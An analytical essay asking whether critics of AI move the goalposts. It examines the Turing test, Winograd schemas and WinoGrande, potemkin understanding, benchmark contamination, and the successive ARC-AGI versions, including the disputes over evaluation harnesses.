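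In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern largely agreed with Turing. They accepted that the right behaviour is enough, and called it "arbitrary chauvinism" to demand that a thinking machine also have a certain biology or history. But they objected to testing machines through conversation, because a machine must pretend to have a height and parents to pass. In the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the test, the programs produced puns, jokes and emotional outbursts, and almost never answered a question directly. The judges had five minutes, which they thought was far too short to get past the jokes. They proposed a replacement before any machine had passed the Turing test, so they were not moving the goalposts.

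Two years later, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30 percent of the judges in a contest, roughly the share Turing had forecast. The website Commonsense Reasoning reports that the result made researchers more interested in alternatives to the Turing test. This looks more like moving the goalposts than anything else in this history, but the alternative they turned to had been published before the contest.

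*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Bergen, 2025) gave the first strong evidence of a pass in the form Turing described, with a person and a machine competing to seem human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

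The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. They chose this persona, and the two models to play it, after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study.

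The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Prolific | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76 | 69 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65 | 45 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47 | 26 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42 | 28 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 27 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25 | 17 | 21 |

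Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before running the studies. They counted a machine as passing if interrogators did not do significantly better than chance, about 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona, but neither passed reliably without it, because the undergraduates could tell them from people. The studies included ELIZA to check that interrogators were trying. Interrogators usually spotted it, so the 50 percent results were not just random guessing.

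Turing's own forecast set a lower mark, with a machine needing to fool the interrogator only 30 percent of the time. Both models reached this mark without the persona when the two groups are combined, and ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific workers. Hardly anyone thinks that ELIZA understands anything, so its score is good evidence, regardless of how the newer models did, that 30 percent was too low a mark to mean much.

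The 73 percent is harder to interpret. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks cannot explain it, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in each game, but this seems too strong. No machine can really be more human than a person, so a rate far above 50 percent means that interrogators had a misleading idea of how AI writes, and that the real people sometimes matched that idea better than the machine did. The interrogators' reasons support this. They most often cited style, such as a typo or a more human turn of phrase, and some judged ELIZA to be the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. A machine instructed to send short, slangy messages could therefore beat a person on style alone.

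Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. They wrote this after the pass, so it is fair to ask whether it is another excuse. Their evidence comes from how the interrogators behaved. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness *didn't* know something. This evidence would have been just as strong if every model had failed.

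Béchard writes in Scientific American that GPT-4.5's passing the Turing test barely made the news, and he blames the habit of raising the standard each time a machine meets it. But the news would also have received little coverage if most people who follow the subject had stopped regarding the test as decisive decades earlier, so the lack of coverage doesn't show which explanation is right.

Turing stated a criterion of sorts, and a machine met it in 2025. He died in 1954 and could not have replaced it, so the third condition fails for him. It also fails for Block, Gunderson and others who rejected the test in advance. To show that the goalposts moved, a critic would need to find someone who had said that passing would show thought and who changed their mind after 2025. Skeptics may now ask for longer conversations or expert interrogators, both of which Jones and Bergen suggest for future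 studies. Turing did not say whether the interrogators should be laypeople or experts, so skeptics can ask for experts in good faith. But he suggested five minutes, so a longer conversation would be a harder test than his. Levesque and his co-authors objected to the five-minute limit years before a machine passed, and a skeptic who did the same is more convincing than one who first objects now.

### Winograd schemas

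Levesque and his co-authors named their replacement test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to be using what they know about councils, protests and violence.

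A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. Each contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two parties, and swapping the word changes which one it refers to. The designers ruled out pairs that a program could solve without reading the whole sentence. For example, they excluded a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic, since only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic. They also excluded pairs that a program could solve by noticing which words usually occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". A machine sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A rule such as "choose the party mentioned last" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 percent on average.

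Levesque and colleagues described a strong claim, that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense that people usually reserve for one another. They thought it best to make only a weaker claim, that such a machine would be behaving in a way that shows thinking when people do it. But they left little room for other explanations. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could produce the right answer to Winograd's example, and hoped that the schemas would be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge body of text would not help much. To pass, a machine would have to come near human accuracy, presumably close to 100 percent.

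The same paper has two passages that are in tension over how a machine may pass. In one, the proposers say they are agnostic, and if statistical methods over large bodies of text work better than explicit knowledge, "so be it". In the other, they say that systems relying on statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. Levesque went further in his lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*, whose abstract appears as Levesque (2014). He asked what a convincing semblance of behaviour shows if cheap tricks can achieve it, and answered that the science of AI should care about the behaviour itself, "what it depends on, and how it can be achieved".

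So skeptics had a way to discount a pass before any machine achieved one. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records whether they used it. Morgenstern and Gary Marcus also co-wrote the paper, but Levesque did not.

The Winograd Schema Challenge drew several early warnings that it would not do what its designers hoped. In an email to Davis on 5 February 2011, Hofstadter said he expected "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding at all. He also thought Winograd's sentence was one type of example among thousands, and that treating it as the central problem would attract clever engineers and put nobody to work on the larger one. The email was private at the time, but Davis later published it as a correct prediction of his own failure, which is a good reason to trust it. Hofstadter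 seems to have learned from chess. In 1979 he had assumed that a hard task needs a general intelligence, and this time he warned against that assumption in advance.

Others raised similar doubts. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said in April 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan, first author of the 2022 paper, was a graduate student when he built the first system to score much better than chance. Craig Boutilier asked the proposers in 2012 whether passing alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013 that systems should also explain their answers, but the designers rejected this because they saw no clear way to grade explanations.

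For several years the machines did badly. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 percent on 60 pronoun problems taken from literature and similar sources. In 2018 systems built on BERT, Google's language model, did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Then, in May 2019, Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1 percent.

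GPT-3 scored nearly 90 percent on Winograd schemas in 2020 without the special training on them that some other models had received. By 2021, when the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* in Quanta Magazine, the best models had reached about 97 percent on one widely used set, roughly what people score. Mitchell was unconvinced, partly because models could solve some of the sentences through word associations. She also argued that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language cannot acquire that. If she is right, a model trained only on text could never have shown understanding by passing a written test, so the Winograd schemas were the wrong test from the start. She therefore proposed starting with a machine's grasp of basic facts about space, time and objects, of the sort that infants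 seem to have.

Kocijan and colleagues wrote that two of the designers' assumptions "turned out to be false". The designers had assumed that a system which solved the challenge would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and that it could act intelligently in the way Turing described. Kocijan and colleagues had expected that a solution would let them build machines capable of tasks considered unique to human intelligence, and they called the defeat sobering. They explained that the first assumption rested on a mistaken inference that machines must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people do.

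They said that the challenge had largely been overcome and that their claim about it was mistaken, although they could have appealed to the earlier passage about the spirit of the test and said that the language models had broken the rules. Davis and Morgenstern had argued for that claim in 2012, so this was a real concession.

They did replace the criterion, though, and some of their reasons were independent of the machines' success. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from common word patterns, which the designers' published rules prohibited. That was a flaw whatever the models scored, but it cannot account for most of the result, because a system that got all 37 right and scored 90.1 percent overall must still have answered about 89 percent of the other sentences correctly. Kocijan and colleagues put more weight on evidence from outside the schemas,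 such as the nonsensical answers that language models still gave in 2022 and the gibberish that speech transcription produced from sensible speech. They also cite experiments in which scores on the schemas fell sharply once researchers tightened the evaluation.

Another part of their reasoning is less secure. If the evidence that the models lack common sense is weaker than they thought, the models' success on the schemas may be better evidence of common sense than they allow. They did not discuss this possibility at length, although they granted that models able to solve the existing schemas might also solve schemas about subjects the collection does not cover.

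They thought a successor test might have to give up the clear-cut pass mark and have systems read a long document and give free-form answers about it, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots now do both every day, with mixed results. Because the proposal includes no standard for doing them well enough, nobody can say whether AI has met it. The old test's clear pass mark is a large part of why its designers could admit that machines had passed.

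This case comes closest to meeting the four conditions for a goalpost move. Named people stated a criterion, machines came within a few points of human accuracy on it, and some of those people then replaced it. The charge fails on the last condition because they had independent evidence that the test was flawed and that machines failed elsewhere, but it fails more narrowly than it does for Hofstadter and chess.

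### The cases compared

| | Chess | Turing test | Winograd schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim beforehand | Hofstadter, 1979: a program that beats everyone will have general intelligence | Turing, 1950: machines will fool interrogators, and people will come to speak of machines as thinking | Levesque and colleagues, 2012: a machine that answers correctly behaves as thinking people do |
| Earlier doubts | Davis, by his own recollection | Gunderson 1964, Block 1981, French 2000 | Hofstadter and Hovy 2011, Boutilier 2012 |
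| Pass | Deep Blue, 1997 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | 90 percent in 2019, about 97 percent by 2021 |
| Proposer's response | Dropped the claim in 1996, after one game | None; Turing died in 1954 | Davis and Morgenstern called the assumptions behind the test false in 2022 |
| Verdict | A failed prediction, not a goalpost move | No goalpost move by Turing or the early objectors | Criterion replaced, mostly for independent reasons |

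These cases are not a fair sample of skeptics, because they include only claims that were written down and kept, and people who publish their predictions are probably more careful than people who don't. If someone told friends in 1990 that chess was the height of human intelligence, and told them in 1998 that it was mere calculation, there is no record to check. The accusation that "we" or "people" move the goalposts may be true of that person even if it is false of Hofstadter and Davis.

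### What people do when they hear that AI is improving

Psychologists can use experiments to study the majority of people, whose views went unrecorded. Erik Santoro and Monin, at Stanford, noticed that people discussing the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. They suspected that people define themselves partly by contrast with other groups, and that AI had become one of those groups. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the rest of their work.

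They first drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI shares, such as using language, using logic, remembering and recognizing faces. The other ten were traits they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. They asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, even on doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared abilities and large for the distinctive traits.

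In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential than those who read about trees. The effect also appeared when the researchers only told participants that AI was improving. The published paper reports five studies with 5,111 participants. The researchers named the result the AI effect, an old term for discounting whatever machines can do.

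But Santoro and Monin's findings do not quite fit that term. They had predicted that people would also downgrade the shared abilities. Instead, readers who learned that machines were getting better at logic still rated logic as important to human nature. Participants kept the old criteria and gave more weight to others that AI had not met, whereas McCorduck's critics said "but that's not thinking" about whatever a computer had just done.

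The question in the experiments was also about being human, which is different from understanding. A person could decide that love is more central to human nature than they had thought and still hold the same view about whether a chatbot understands a newspaper. The change is arguably sensible, because an ability is no longer special to people once machines acquire it. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study had a similar problem. They had to tell a person from a machine, and once machines knew a great deal, ignorance became a better sign of a person than knowledge.

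Whether a machine understands a sentence shouldn't depend on how many machines can answer questions about it, just as whether a child understands fractions doesn't depend on how many other children do. A skeptic who raises the standard for understanding as machines improve has confused it with the standard for being distinctively human, which does depend on what machines can do. Santoro and Monin's experiments show that news about AI makes people think harder about what is distinctively human. Some of them could easily confuse the two standards without noticing, but the experiments did not test whether they do.

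## The reply that earlier tests were badly designed

Davis and Morgenstern came to think that the Winograd schemas were a poor test of common sense. Many skeptics accused of moving the goalposts say the same of other tests.

A poor test lacks construct validity, which Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe as the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A model's score of 97 percent on a set of sentences can be a correct count of its right answers and still be poor evidence of common sense.

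Every test has some flaw, so a skeptic can always find one to object to after a machine passes. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the score the flaw explains and how the skeptic knows about it.

### How a score can mislead

A shortcut is a way to get right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. One invented Winograd pair consists of "The kitten ran from the bulldozer because it was noisy" and the same sentence with "frightened" instead of "noisy". A program that knows nothing about fear could count how often each word appears near "kitten" and near "bulldozer" in a large body of text, and so work out what "it" refers to in both sentences. Pairing the sentences doesn't prevent this, because "noisy" is associated with bulldozers and "frightened" with kittens. Counting doesn't help with "Anna paid Beth because she had sold the bicycle" and its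 alternative with "bought", because neither name is associated with buying or selling. A reader has to know that buyers pay sellers.

The designers of the schemas had banned pairs like the kitten and the bulldozer, but 37 sentences of that kind got in, so *Back to Square One* (2021) reports results separately for the other 236. The 90.1 percent score mentioned earlier shows that this shortcut explains little of the pass.

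A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Developers train language models on text from the web, where published tests end up, often with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and the usual way to prevent it is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reports the best scores only on puzzles it has not published, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

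Keeping test puzzles secret doesn't prevent a subtler version of the problem, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on puzzles much like nearly every secret one. The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. The puzzles are grids of coloured cells, which the foundation presents to models as numbers. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stands for which colour.

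That is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material, but weaker evidence against its score. Someone who has done a thousand crosswords knows the setters' conventions but still has to solve the next one. Such practice makes a high score a weaker sign that a model can adapt to something new, but it doesn't make the score worthless.

When researchers change a test to remove contamination, they need to keep everything else the same. In October 2026 the company Artificial Analysis overhauled its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the new version contains a large share of secret tasks and deliberately ambiguous ones, and Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. If the only change had been to make the tasks secret, the fall would suggest that those models had trained on the old ones.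 Because the new version also added ambiguous tasks, the models may instead be worse at guessing what an unclear request means.

### What WinoGrande changed

The best-known attempt to repair the Winograd schemas was *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of about 44,000 sentences of the same general type. Systems had come close to human scores on the original schemas, and the paper starts from the view that they had done so without gaining any common sense. Using that view as evidence would be circular, but the paper uses it as a reason to look for shortcuts, which is fair.

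Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the sentences. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that each worker got a randomly chosen topic from a WikiHow article, to prevent repetitive sentences, and that other workers checked that the sentences were hard but not ambiguous to people. Writers were also instructed to avoid word associations like the one between bulldozers and noise.

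These precautions apply to one sentence at a time, but a large collection can still contain patterns that nobody would notice in a single sentence. For example, words with pleasant overtones might tend to go with one kind of answer. To find such patterns, the makers wrote a filter called AfLite. It uses RoBERTa, a language model, to turn every sentence into a list of numbers. It then trains 64 simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 sentences, and tests them on sentences they were not trained on. If more than 75 percent of the classifiers get a sentence right, the filter marks it as too easy. It discards up to 500 such sentences at a time and repeats the process. The final set has 12,282 sentences, a little over a quarter of the original.

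The assumption is that such a simple classifier cannot reason, so any answer it finds must have been on the surface. But the classifier uses numbers from RoBERTa, and these could reflect a correct understanding of the sentence. The filter can't distinguish that from a surface cue, so it would throw out the sentence as easy even if RoBERTa had understood it.

AfLite also damaged the pairing that made the original schemas clever. Kocijan and colleagues point out that it often removes only one sentence of a pair. If the remaining sentence agrees with a word association, it is easy, and a system can follow the association without being penalized. They found that many WinoGrande sentences are still easy to solve by word correlation. The repaired test therefore removed shortcuts that appear across a whole collection, but let back in some that the original designers had worked to exclude.

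### Exams written for people

Mancoridis works at MIT, and Keyon Vafa also led the study of the Manhattan street map. Their paper is about the flaw of using questions designed for people, which would remain even if every question were new and free of shortcuts.

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking a few questions, because pupils misunderstand haikus in a small number of predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this idea. An interpretation of a concept, f, is a function that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that someone with an interpretation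 in F_h can answer all correctly only if that interpretation is f*.

A good exam for people consists of keystones. Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If F_l is the same as F_h, the set for people, the exam works for models too. Otherwise, a model might agree with the correct interpretation, f*, on every keystone and still have the wrong interpretation. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, and calls each question that the model then gets wrong a potemkin. In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write a verse that follows it, and then correctly says that its verse does not rhyme.

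Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. Their formal result shows only that the exams are valid *if* the sets of human and model interpretations are the same. An exam is valid for a model as long as none of the model's possible misunderstandings would let it pass. A model could make bizarre mistakes that no human would make, and an ordinary exam could catch every one. So the argument alone doesn't show that human exams are invalid for models. It identifies an assumption that people make when they use these exams, and someone has to check whether it holds.

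"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. It asked the models to define each concept, treating a correct definition as the keystone, and they got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. It then gave them three tasks that required using the concepts. The potemkin rate is the share of task questions a model got wrong, counting only the concepts it had defined correctly.

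| Task | What the model had to do | Overall rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | Write an example that meets set constraints | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude-3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude-3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

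Classification is the best result, although it looks like the worst. A coin toss gets half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 would match random guessing. A rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 28 percent of the answers wrong.

They also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked, in a separate query, which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the average was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In another procedure, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The rate of wrong grades, doubled to put it on the same scale, was 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model that approves its own wrong answer counts as consistent. But the bound holds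 only if every wrong grade reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, and a model may also misgrade an answer because it wrote a muddled question.

The study's main weakness is that it has no human comparison group. Its central claim is that no person would define a concept correctly and then misuse it in these ways, and it supports this with examples that the researchers judged "qualitatively". Economics students who can recite the definition of a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities, quite often fail to find one. If people who pass the definition question also misuse the concept a quarter of the time, then a correct definition was never a reliable sign of understanding, even in people.

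Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that one would not trust a student who had only stated the quadratic formula. They therefore reran the analysis with keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions. If all ten answers had to be right, a model that is right 95 percent of the time would pass only about 60 percent of the time.

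The mathematics has a related problem. An interpretation is a fixed function, so a single wrong label means that f is not f* and counts as a failure to understand, a standard nobody meets for any concept. Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. Models had to write examples that used dialogue, included the word "gravity", or made every number in a payoff table different, and a model can fail the extra requirement even if it understands what a paradox is. For the psychological biases, the correct answer for a Reddit post was whatever most of three psychologists thought.

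Still, a 40 percent error rate in producing examples of concepts that a model has just defined is high, and slips probably don't account for all of it. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025. The reasoning models among them contradicted themselves much less than GPT-4o did, but DeepSeek-R1 was no better than average at using the concepts. The study is well worth repeating on current systems, this time with students taking the same test.

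### When the reply is fair

A skeptic can justify calling the old test bad in one of two ways. One is to have described the flaw before any machine passed, as Hofstadter did for the Winograd schemas in a 2011 email to Davis. The description has to be specific, as his was. Saying that no test is perfect is not enough, even in advance.

A skeptic can also show the flaw with an experiment that could have gone against them. Mancoridis and colleagues published after models had already done well on school and professional exams, so they cannot claim to have predicted the problem. But if the seven models had used the concepts as reliably as they defined them, the study would have been evidence against the view that exams fail to measure understanding in models. A simpler experiment works for the Winograd sentences. A researcher can delete the one word that differs between the paired sentences and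 ask the same question. Without that word, the sentence doesn't determine the answer, so a system that still beats 50 percent has found a shortcut.

Both routes leave open how large the flaw was. A skeptic who only mentions the 37 associative sentences has shown no more than the undisputed point that the test was imperfect.

A flaw in a test is just as real when it is found late. Late discovery does raise the suspicion that nobody would have looked for the flaw if the machine had failed, and that suspicion is justified more often than not. If anyone can repeat an experiment that shows the flaw, the suspicion goes away.

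### Failing a flawed test

If the test was bad, it was also bad when machines were failing it. The earlier example with probabilities showed this for a test that systems can pass too easily without understanding. Other flaws make systems fail even though they have the ability.

The same skeptic begins with a probability of 0.1 that a system understands and thinks a system without understanding would pass with probability 0.05. Suppose the test is so awkward that a system with understanding would pass only 30 percent of the time, not 90 percent as she had thought. A failure now lowers her probability to about 0.076, instead of 0.012 on her old figures, so she learns almost nothing from it. A pass would still raise her probability to 0.40.

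The filtered WinoGrande set has something of this flaw, because the filtering removed sentences that were easy for classifiers built on RoBERTa. A model much like RoBERTa will do badly on the rest partly because of that filtering. The potemkin study's own argument creates a similar difficulty. If models go wrong in ways unlike people, we can't infer that a model understands from answers that would show understanding in a person. But we also can't easily infer that it *doesn't* understand from a mistake that would show confusion in a person, such as a botched rhyme, since the cause may be quite different.

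In July 2026 OpenAI complained of a flaw of this kind in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent, and the earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and began dropping the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of past moves and its own brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

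OpenAI has an interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the secret ones. But it ran a real experiment, and ARC Prize later found an even larger effect on the secret games with a newer model. GPT-5.5's score of 0.4 percent partly reflected what the harness had deleted, so it did not by itself show that the model could not learn an unfamiliar game. Skeptics who are quick to find fault with tests that machines pass should have examined this one just as closely.

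### ARC-AGI, three versions of one idea

ARC-AGI makes the charge of moving the goalposts look stronger than any other benchmark does. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and his foundation has replaced it twice. The paper proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than performance at particular tasks. By that definition, a program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games may be very skilled but not very intelligent. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps the definition and describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet's subject is intelligence, not understanding, but he has made the familiar complaint that language models retrieve patterns from training and cannot cope with anything really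 new.

| Version | Task | Time a person needs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it | About 30 seconds | GPT-3, 0% (2020); GPT-4o, 5% (2024); o3, 75.7% and 87.5% (December 2024) |
| 2 (March 2025) | The same, with more steps of reasoning | About 300 seconds | Opus 4.5, 37.6% (December 2025) |
| 3 (March 2026) | Play a game with no instructions and no stated goal | Usually a few minutes, at most about 20 | Opus 4.6, 0.50% (March 2026); GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

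OpenAI's o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before answering, passed version 1 in December 2024. It scored 75.7 percent within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that passing did not amount to AGI, and that he had said so dozens of times that year. He guessed that o3 might score below 30 percent on the planned second version, while a smart person would score over 95 percent without training.

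A critic could read this as Chollet moving the goalposts on the day of o3's result, but several facts count against that reading. In the same post, he says that version 2 had been in the works since 2022, when language models were scoring about zero on version 1. Because he wrote this on the day of the result, it is weak evidence by itself. But he also says that work had begun on a third version, in an entirely different format, before version 2 had come out. In December 2025, when the foundation had already previewed version 3, the top verified commercial model was still at 37.6 percent on version 2 (ARC Prize, 2025), so version 3 was not prompted by a pass on version 2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmarks, describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the last one had revealed. That is true of the contents, but it makes the order of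 events look more reactive than it was.

There was also good evidence, apart from o3, that version 1 could be passed without much intelligence. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20 percent with a program that searched blindly through combinations of hand-written operations, and by 2024 an ensemble of cheap competition entries had reached 81 percent on the secret puzzles. Nobody thinks those entries were generally intelligent, so their scores cast doubt on ARC-AGI-1 as a test of intelligence, as ELIZA's results did on Turing's 30 percent mark.

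After o3 passed, the foundation required every reported score to include its cost, since the high-compute run had cost several hundred thousand dollars for 100 puzzles. Chollet's definition had included efficiency since 2019, but he meant how much experience a system needs to learn something, and dollars per puzzle are only a loose stand-in for that. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the foundation had not been able to test a version without that training, so nobody knew how much it had helped.

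### The dispute over the harness

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems by how few moves they need. For each level, the foundation divides a typical human's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent for that level. Later levels count for more. It is a little misleading to say that humans solve 100 percent of the games and AI scores 0.50 percent, because the human figure means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games under the rule for AI. The gap in March was still very large, since a system that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored almost 7 percent.

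The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from around the beginning of May, reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Opus 5 later reached 30.16 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same secret games. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI had asked in July.

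Many people took the higher number as the news. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. It also reports many researchers' objection that the 99.9 percent relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which TNW had also printed, mixes the two harnesses. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8. The article also points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

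Does the adapter count as cheating? In March the foundation had said, with good reason, that its official leaderboard would use no harness. It had tested Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had built while looking at a few of the games. The score went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and stayed at 0 on another. The score measured the researchers' own insights into certain games, which they had built into the harness.

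Keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next is different, because it gives the model no hints about the games, and OpenAI's ordinary products do it all the time. The human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The 99.9 percent is therefore the fairer figure for judging whether AI can learn these games as efficiently as people do, while the 62.7 percent is better for comparing Astra with its competitors. The foundation reasonably wants an AGI to manage with notes alone, but the human testers did not have to meet that requirement.

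The foundation now publishes both numbers, so this rule change made the test easier to pass. Critics of skeptics seldom mention changes in that direction.

Harness scores that companies report themselves deserve much less trust. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 with the company's own software, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it released a program that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying recorded human play, to show how little an unchecked score can mean.

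Astra's result may also be partly due to practice. Developers had six months to generate lookalike games and train on them, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier versions. The secret games differ by design from the published ones, which makes practice less useful, and Astra's notes show it working out a shorthand for each game's rules as it played. That looks like learning, though a heavily practised player might keep similar notes.

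### Whether a new version is a goalpost move

Versions 2 and 3 do not meet the four conditions. The foundation has kept one definition of intelligence and replaced the tests, which it had always described as indicators. It began work on version 3 before machines had passed version 2, and it says it began version 2 before they had passed version 1. It had reasons for thinking version 1 weak that did not depend on o3. It has also publicly admitted a mistake. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when the AI won, but Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

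The critics still have a different point. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation says that it will build new versions as AI advances. Because it announced this in advance, it is not moving the goalposts when it releases a new version. But for the same reason, no pass on any single version can show that the gap has closed, and the foundation said when it launched version 3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. That leaves only the criterion Chollet gave in December 2024, that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans and hard for AI.

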